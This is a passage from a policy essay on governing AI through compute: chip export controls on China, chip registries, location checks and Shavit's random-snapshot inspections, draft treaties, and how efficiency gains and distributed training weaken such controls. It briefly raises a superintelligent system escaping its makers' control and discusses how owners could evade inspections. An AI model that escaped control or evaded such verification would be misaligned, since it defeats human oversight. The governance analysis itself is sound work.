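DeepSeek's training run is good evidence against the 2022 rule. It used the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with that rule, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote their software to make the most of the chip's slower links, even reserving part of each processor to manage communication. The run is much weaker evidence against the later rules, since companies could legally import the H800 until late 2023. Controls that leave a company with a few thousand good chips cannot prevent a run of that size, but they can still prevent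 one thirty times larger.

DeepSeek's statements support the view that compute held it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to scale up. DeepSeek had some incentive to blame its model's weaknesses on a chip shortage, but its explanation fits the scaling laws, and it had no apparent interest in making the controls look effective.

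### A brake, or a spur to self-sufficiency

The strongest recent evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers comes from the rule on renting. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies affected, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a threat to Chinese model developers in general.

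These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within days of the rule, and chips are only part of the explanation. Chinese developers have also trained models on the answers of more capable American models, a technique called distillation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. One of the people told the Business Times that these safeguards had already delayed GLM-5.5. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the Commerce Department's rule and how much to the American companies' safeguards.

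The overall gap between the two countries is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Supporters of the controls can point out that China has stayed behind despite its excellent engineers, and critics can reply that seven months is a small lead for such a large effort. Neither side knows what the gap would have been without the controls. The figure is also weak evidence of what stricter controls would do, because for most of that period Chinese companies could buy H800s or H20s, rent better chips abroad or buy from smugglers.

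Critics also argue that the controls encourage China to build an industry that the United States cannot influence. An American business raised this objection to the 2022 rule through a member of Congress, warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods the rule blocked. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia had designed for them. When customers cannot rely on American chips, or their government tells them not to buy any, they turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which can use the revenue to improve their products.

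A shortage of chips can also lead developers to find better methods. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, matches models with two to three trillion. But American companies can apply similar methods to many more chips.

The argument that the controls slow China's progress is stronger in the short run. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before October 2022, so the controls cannot be the only reason for its pursuit of self-sufficiency, and Huawei's output in 2025 was still small. Over a decade, critics who say the controls speed up that pursuit could be right, especially if Chinese companies learn to make competitive lithography machines and memory. The United States would then have lost much of its influence over how AI develops in China, including any chance to use chip supplies to negotiate limits on dangerous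 training runs.

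## Monitoring chips and verifying international agreements

A limit on training runs would be worth negotiating with China only if each government could check that the other was keeping it. Miller had expected most nations to sign a treaty on AGI and then break it, because other countries would be unlikely to discover a secret programme. But a programme that needs tens of thousands of chips is harder to hide.

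How much verification could achieve depends on why states would race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so knowing more about the rival doesn't by itself stop anyone. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it expects the other to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a trust dilemma. People who want to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army might also escape its makers' control, and whoever did control it would have unprecedented power over their own citizens.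 A state that accepted these arguments would need only reliable evidence that the others had stopped racing to stop as well.

Leaders may not accept all of Katzke and Futerman's argument. A government confident that it could control the system would still cheat if it expected to go undetected, so the checks have to be good enough to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Inspectors may be able to recognize such a project by its size, but they can't tell its purpose from the hardware, because civilian AI uses the same chips. They therefore have to find out what the chips were used for as well as who owns them.

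### Which methods are ready

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Deployable methods exist at least as working prototypes. Near-term methods need engineering but no new research, and methods that need research have no working prototype. These are the ratings for the methods most relevant to a treaty:

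| Method | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable |
| Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Monitoring of power use | Deployable for rough detection |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research |
| Proof of what a chip trained | Needs research |
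| Switching chips off remotely | Needs research, and politically speculative |
| Approval of a training run by several governments' cryptographic keys | Speculative |

### Who has the chips, and where they are

A registry would give each AI chip a permanent serial number at the factory and record every later sale. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) estimated that fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips, so an international body could count what they produce. Many more companies cut up the finished wafers and package the chips, so Shavit proposes that each holder sign for what it receives. The last recorded holder would then be responsible for any that go missing. Finding chips sold before the registry existed would be harder.

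Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. An executive order from Biden, since revoked, required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at anybody's code. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share records. These measures don't cover a developer that owns its chips.

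Cloud companies can guess quite accurately whether a customer is training a model. In one set of tests across ten model designs, software guessed correctly 95% of the time. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a customer tries to disguise the training as something else.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random question over the internet. The chip signs its answer with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

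greatest possible distance = 300 kilometres per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server's message within one millisecond, it must be within 150 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The chip is usually closer, since networks carry signals more slowly than light travels in a vacuum. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimated that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

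Nvidia has since put a version of this into use with its Fleet Intelligence tool, which estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November the company said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses its records in audits. Those GPUs make up around 1% of the world's AI chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and that CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That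 is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks like these. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under that version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of the Act becoming law, that exported AI chips have a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose among location signals, audits at the buyer's site and other methods. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists statements by the companies themselves as an option, which would be a much weaker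 check.

The bill calls the audits "periodic", and Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. Rehman also thought the one-year deadline was far too long.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but announced its own tracking requirement within three weeks. The existence of Nvidia's tool is strong evidence that tracking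 is feasible, at least for owners who cooperate.

The Act is one of the three chip measures that lawmakers plan to attach to the annual defence bill. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three, but Faisal wrote on 4 December that lawmakers could release the full defence package within days. Even if the Act passes, it would establish only where a chip is. An American inspector would know that 30,000 chips were still in the Malaysian data centre that bought them, but not what they were computing.

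### Inspecting data centres

Power use gives a rough indication of what a data centre is doing, because training draws a high and steady load for weeks. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But climate simulations and financial models use power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training. A treaty body that relied on this evidence alone would sometimes accuse a government wrongly.

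Inspectors could visit data centres without any new technology, and rival states have accepted similar inspections of weapons. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits. Inspectors can count chips by sight, as they do missiles, but they cannot see what the chips are computing.

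### Catching a Chinchilla

Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system to close this gap. It is meant to let an inspector determine, with high probability, whether anyone has used a large number of AI chips for a training run that breaks an agreed rule. The rule could limit total compute, forbid certain training data or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. The chips' owner does not have to reveal its data or model.

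The system has these steps:

1. **A directory.** An international body records who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. **Snapshots.** At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip computes a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores this where the owner cannot change it.
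3. **A transcript.** The owner records how it trained each model, including the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights at intervals.
4. **Sampling.** Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory, and visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. **Matching.** For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights. The two sides check it on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, by repeating parts of the training and comparing the results.
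6. **Applying the rule.** Once the transcript has passed, programs on the same cluster check whether the run was allowed.

A single snapshot can incriminate an owner because a large model's weights depend on everything that happened in training. Even a small part of the weights has far more than 2 to the power of a million possible values, so an owner would find it very hard to invent an innocent training history that ends in exactly those numbers. Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who could predict them would load harmless weights just beforehand.

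Inspectors do not need to see most of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 30 days. Shavit assumes, in the cheat's favour, that chips reach their full rated speed, so the run takes about 3,800 of them, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it takes at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. One inspection therefore has a chance of 0.038 × 0.95, about 3.6%, of finding evidence. To catch the company with 90% probability, the number of inspections s has to satisfy

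(1 − 0.036)ˢ ≤ 0.1,

which gives about 63 chips a month. Shavit's figures for other sizes of run, with the same owner and the same 30 days, show how quickly the work falls as runs get larger:

| Size of the secret run | Chips it needs | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 120 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,800 | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 49,000 | 60 |

Training more slowly on fewer chips barely helps the company avoid detection, because inspectors then have more months to find the chips. However, a snapshot from early in a run shows only a model that is still within the limit. The method reliably catches runs twice the size inspectors are looking for, so to catch runs at the legal limit, they would have to look for runs half that size.

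Several companies might each contribute a few chips to a single training run, perhaps on a government's orders. To address this, Shavit proposes treating the whole world as a single owner. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. His ten million chips equal 30 million H100s, about twice the world's total early in 2026, so the estimate has held up fairly well.

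### What the design still lacks

The matching step is the weakest part. It builds on proof of learning, a method in which parts of a training run are reproduced to show that a developer trained the model, and researchers have already found ways to fake such proofs. Shavit's problem is harder because a cheating developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on hiding a run than on the run itself. He leaves a provably secure method to future research, but suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, since an owner has to submit its transcript before it knows how they will examine it.

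He also proposes that owners commit to their settings and data before training starts, which would make it much harder to invent a false training history afterwards. But he found no way to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes. This gap matters more now than in 2023.

AI chips also run weather models and other scientific programs, and there is no known simple way for a chip to detect that it is training a neural network. Until there is one, Shavit would exempt some chips from taking snapshots. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor, and governments would have to press owners to include more over time.

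Building the necessary features into chips would also take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If development started now, that point would come between mid-2032 and late 2034. Some of the groundwork exists. The H100 has a secret key fixed in it at the factory and checks that its built-in software is genuine. Nvidia has used such software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs. However, the H100's protections were designed to keep a cloud customer's data secure, not to stop an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time from tampering with the chip.

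Ansari does not think governance hardware has to withstand every attack. A state with advanced laboratories could probably defeat the protections on one chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could find the damage afterwards. A more serious risk is a hidden weakness that a state introduces during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip of that type.

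### How the early pessimists changed

Yudkowsky's position changed the most. In June 2022, in a list of reasons why he expected AGI to be lethal, he wrote that humanity could not simply decide not to build it, because "GPUs are everywhere" and algorithms kept improving. Nine months later, in an essay for TIME magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that governments should shut down all the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

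The chip industry hardly changed in those nine months, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT and people were talking about AI. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky said he had felt a "tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing that AGI might cause human extinction, tended to answer that maybe nobody should build it. He offered his plan as what survival would require, without predicting that governments would adopt it. He attributed his hope to the public's reaction, and didn't say that hardware had made a ban seem more feasible to him. But nearly every measure in the plan depends on hardware, including a government count of a particular kind of chip, although he had once dismissed controls on supercomputers.

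In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a very low limit that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring.

MIRI's staff turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to register them and accept monitoring. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered group could not reach the banned level in any useful time. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since DeepSeek's V3 took more than three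 times as much compute and Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much.

In 2010, when the institute still had its old name, its researchers thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce. Its researchers now believe their draft treaty, which relies on tracking chips and checking their use, would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect today, but they found that the political will was missing. Goertzel, another early pessimist, did not change his view in this way. He opposed a pause in 2023, saying that the systems of the time were not capable of becoming human-level general intelligences.

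A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would make training runs much harder to detect. A run of that size takes about 320 H100s for 90 days and draws roughly 450 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite picture or on a national grid. Even the lowest estimate of the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, which was 10,000, would be enough for about thirty such runs at once. Shavit's inspections would also need about 2,300 inspectors, because a run a tenth of the size requires ten times as many. Verification at this level depends almost entirely on knowing where each chip is, and millions are already in use.

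The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban makes sense because a more efficient training method could undermine any fixed limit on computing power. But officials would have to detect ideas and decide which ones are dangerous, a problem Goertzel and Pitt could not solve, and counting chips does little to help with that.

Other treaty proposals focus on hardware. Haydn Belfield, as summarised by Ansari, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Member countries would accept checks, and the agreement would restrict the spread of the most advanced chips.

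### Deterrence and the calls for pacing

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead of a treaty. It predicts that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. No inspectors are needed, because large clusters are hard to hide from other states' spies and satellites. Katzke and Futerman cite the risk of very similar attacks as a reason not to race, since a limited strike might start a war between nuclear powers. Spies could also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. An agreed inspection would give the accused state a way to prove its project was harmless before anyone attacked.

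In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. Asking for tools is realistic because few of the methods for verifying a treaty exist.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had objected to Anthropic's draft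 bill, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

Monitoring compute helps enforce only part of this plan. Officials have to know about a training run to block it, and a large run uses chips that they can count. But counting chips would not reveal a breach of the waiting period, because a model that writes research code for its developer runs on the same chips as one that writes code for paying customers. Someone inside the company would have to see what the model was doing, which is presumably one use for the evaluators. American law can put evaluators inside American companies, but China would have to agree to admit them to Chinese ones.

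### Surveillance and concentrated power

Monitoring chips strengthens the privacy objections, and a registry would help an oppressive government find the chips its opponents use. Shavit limits his system to data-centre chips partly for this reason. He considers it unacceptable to police people's own computers, even though small models can also do serious harm. He also thinks monitoring could reduce one concentration of power by making companies that own huge numbers of chips answer to the public. The limits in the MIRI draft, and especially in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cover much smaller owners, including many university laboratories.

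Remote control of chips is more contentious than monitoring. In one design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed unless its digital licence is periodically renewed. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because these would give hackers a way in. Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue this, since foreign buyers would hesitate to depend on chips that someone in Washington could turn off. But the security argument is still serious, because a switch that works on every AI chip in a country would be a very attractive target for that country's enemies.

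Countries that import chips would be subject to a system they had little part in designing. Ansari thinks many would refuse to let a foreign power disable their computers, and notes that the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Some designers would require a majority of a group of governments to approve disabling any computers, but nobody has worked out in detail how the group would be chosen or what would happen if a member did not respond.

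Shavit's system avoids this by relying on consent. A government can refuse an inspection at any time, and its chips keep running. Other countries would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. They could then impose sanctions, stop selling the country chips or carry out the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, but they would have to judge for themselves which response was worth the risk.

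## How far efficiency gains and cheaper training weaken control through compute

More efficient training methods threaten legal thresholds and the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. They also weaken export controls and inspections, which work best against developers who need tens of thousands of chips.

Developers can reach a given capability with a smaller run if they have better algorithms and data, cheaper chips, or a stronger model to copy. They can also put more compute into the stages after pre-training, or split a run across distant sites.

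### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that this amount had halved about every eight months, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates alongside theirs, equivalent to halving times of 6 and 7½ months.

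Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the eight-month halving continues. Four years contain six halvings, so the requirement falls to

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer could then finish the run in 90 days with about 500 H100s instead of 32,000, drawing 0.7 megawatts instead of 45. The training compute needed for the capability would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after just over two years.

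Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include some gains from the later stages of training. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) studied how quickly other developers catch up after one reaches a new level. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. For example, GPT-4 was the first model in the data to score 20, in March 2023, and the compute needed for that score then fell about 8.6-fold a year until July 2025. The median across all the scores was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.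 Scher's forecast was 20-fold.

The choice of estimate makes an enormous difference to the example:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after four years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000 for 90 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 for 90 days |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10²² FLOP | 3 for 90 days |
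| Scher, forecast | 20-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 for 18 days |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 for 11 hours |

The estimates in the lower rows are hard to believe. All the estimates compare models that companies happened to release, often with uncertain compute figures. Scher's results for single scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had tried nearly the same method as a check on their main results and considered it unreliable. A critic commenting on Scher's post pointed out that newer models may be better prepared for the tests, and that many reason at length before answering, which replaces training compute with inference compute. The critic still expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

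Experiments show slower efficiency gains than comparisons of released models do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a 2.2-fold gain a year for models of around 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the example would need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,300 chips. These experiments leave out improvements in later stages of training and anything companies have kept secret, so the true rate is probably higher.

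Gundlach and colleagues also found that some improvements increase efficiency more in larger runs. Compared with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. They calculated that the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the progress they measured, on a logarithmic scale. Their largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate a long way. But if they are right, a constant halving time overstates how fast the compute requirement falls once runs become small. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with a made-up example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP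 only 1.1 times as efficient.

Even the slower rates would make a fixed compute limit less effective over time. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), regulators would first have to lower the threshold on clusters they already monitor, and later people could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model, regulating AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

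### What OpenAI's loss data show about efficiency

Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses better methods, so METR's November 2026 finding that OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling seven times as fast as before does not by itself show that efficiency is improving much faster. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods to get "effective compute". A developer can raise effective compute tenfold with ten times as many chips or with methods that are ten times as efficient, but only better methods help a developer who has few chips. To separate the two, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model.

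In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) explained the recent pace without assuming a lasting change in the rate of discovery. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. In early 2026 it released two years of research at once, in a model known internally as Spud, and could then catch up on the missed scaling. The published losses fit this account fairly well, because, as Mowshowitz notes, they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the recent pace reflects both stored-up ideas and delayed spending on chips, and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test data was small.

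The loss departs from its trend, but two broader indexes of capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the discrepancy.

METR has stronger evidence about methods from a different company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence.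 The finding suggests that methods are improving faster at one leading developer, but small groups elsewhere will benefit only when those methods leak or somebody else discovers them.

### Cheaper chips

Cheaper chips leave the number of FLOP in a training run unchanged, so they don't help anyone get under a compute threshold. They make the run affordable to more people. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, a dollar buys 4.9 times as much after four years. Sastry and colleagues put the cost of renting enough compute for 10²⁶ FLOP at no less than $100 million. If the eight-month halving also continued, the same capability would cost

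$100 million ÷ (64 × 4.9) ≈ $320,000.

At Epoch AI's tenfold rate it would cost about $2,000.

Costs have fallen this steeply before for narrower tasks. Training a program to classify pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Better algorithms and cheaper chips contributed.

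Lower training costs weaken both rules that cover developers based on their spending and the case for exempting small-scale computing. They also make smuggling more useful, because a buyer who needs 500 chips can smuggle them much more easily than one who needs 32,000.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It saves compute because those answers are much more informative than ordinary web text, and Chinese developers have used it on American models. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and took about 3% as much compute to train. One case with an old and fairly small model does not establish a general rate.

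Distillation weakens compute thresholds because the student model's own training may fall far below them. A regulator can also count the compute used to generate the teacher model's answers, but this is only a small part of the compute the student benefits from, most of which went into training the teacher. Distillation also weakens export controls, since a company that cannot buy the best chips can still collect answers from a model that somebody else trained on them. The teacher's owner has to notice that a customer is collecting answers in bulk and cut the customer off, because regulators cannot fix this by counting chips.

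However, distillation requires a teacher model that somebody has already trained. Epoch AI points out that it lets a developer reach a known level of ability more cheaply but not go beyond existing models. A reader of Scher's post argued that rapid catch-up is less alarming for governance if it depends on copying expensive models. In that case, a limit on the largest training runs would also slow the small developers that copy the resulting models. But the limit would not affect models that already exist, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can use it as a teacher without asking its owner.

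### More compute after pre-training

A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its pre-training, either by using reinforcement learning or by letting it reason longer or make several attempts during inference.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and it attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress did not speed up on a test of machine-learning programming that allows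 only five attempts and no outside tools, which may mean that the gains are concentrated in the kinds of work developers have trained for.

These gains weaken compute thresholds. Even a law that counts reinforcement learning, like California's SB 53, leaves out inference, so a company could stay below the threshold and make up the difference by using more compute each time somebody runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the hundredfold saving is much larger than the tenfold gain Epoch AI cites.

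Reinforcement learning also complicates Pachocki's new proposal for replacing limits on FLOP. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they are better able to understand and monitor their models. A limit on loss automatically accounts for better algorithms and data, because both lower the loss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies at the limit would have an incentive to push reinforcement learning harder, although it brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Counting chips would not reveal a breach, so someone would have to test the model, and scores are hard to compare between developers who process text differently.

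### Training over distant sites

Training usually happens in one place because chips must share their results after each adjustment of the weights. If Llama 3.1 405B were trained at two distant sites, each would have to send the other about 810 gigabytes every time, which would take about 65 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation for each adjustment took ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

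One solution is to let each site work alone for a while and then combine the results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested one such method, called DiLoCo, on small models. Eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often did as well as chips that communicated constantly. With one exchange every 500 adjustments, the sites in the example would work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 65 seconds, losing about 1% of their time.

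Developers have since used such methods for larger models, though the early public examples used far less compute than frontier models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/1,700 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A much larger run would need faster connections or even less frequent exchanges between machines, and would have to handle more machine failures.

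Distributed training mainly weakens detection by satellite or power use, since forty sites drawing about a megawatt each are much harder to spot than one drawing 45 megawatts. It could also weaken the new American rule on renting chips abroad, by making it more practical to train a large model on chips from many unconnected operators. The rule's limit is about 760 H100s per data centre, so a Chinese company would need to rent from 42 data centres to assemble 32,000 chips, which would be expensive and leave 42 sets of billing records. Distributed training still uses the same number of chips and FLOP, so it does not by itself defeat a chip registry, random inspections or a legal threshold based on total compute.

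### Who benefits from efficiency

If efficiency made everybody equally capable, regulating large developers would soon become pointless. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that this does not follow. They adapted an analysis of training data by Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and describe a model's performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Here i is the money a developer invests in compute, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips raise fₕ and better algorithms raise fₐ. Either improvement reduces the money needed to reach a given performance (the access effect) and increases the performance that a given amount of money buys (the performance effect).

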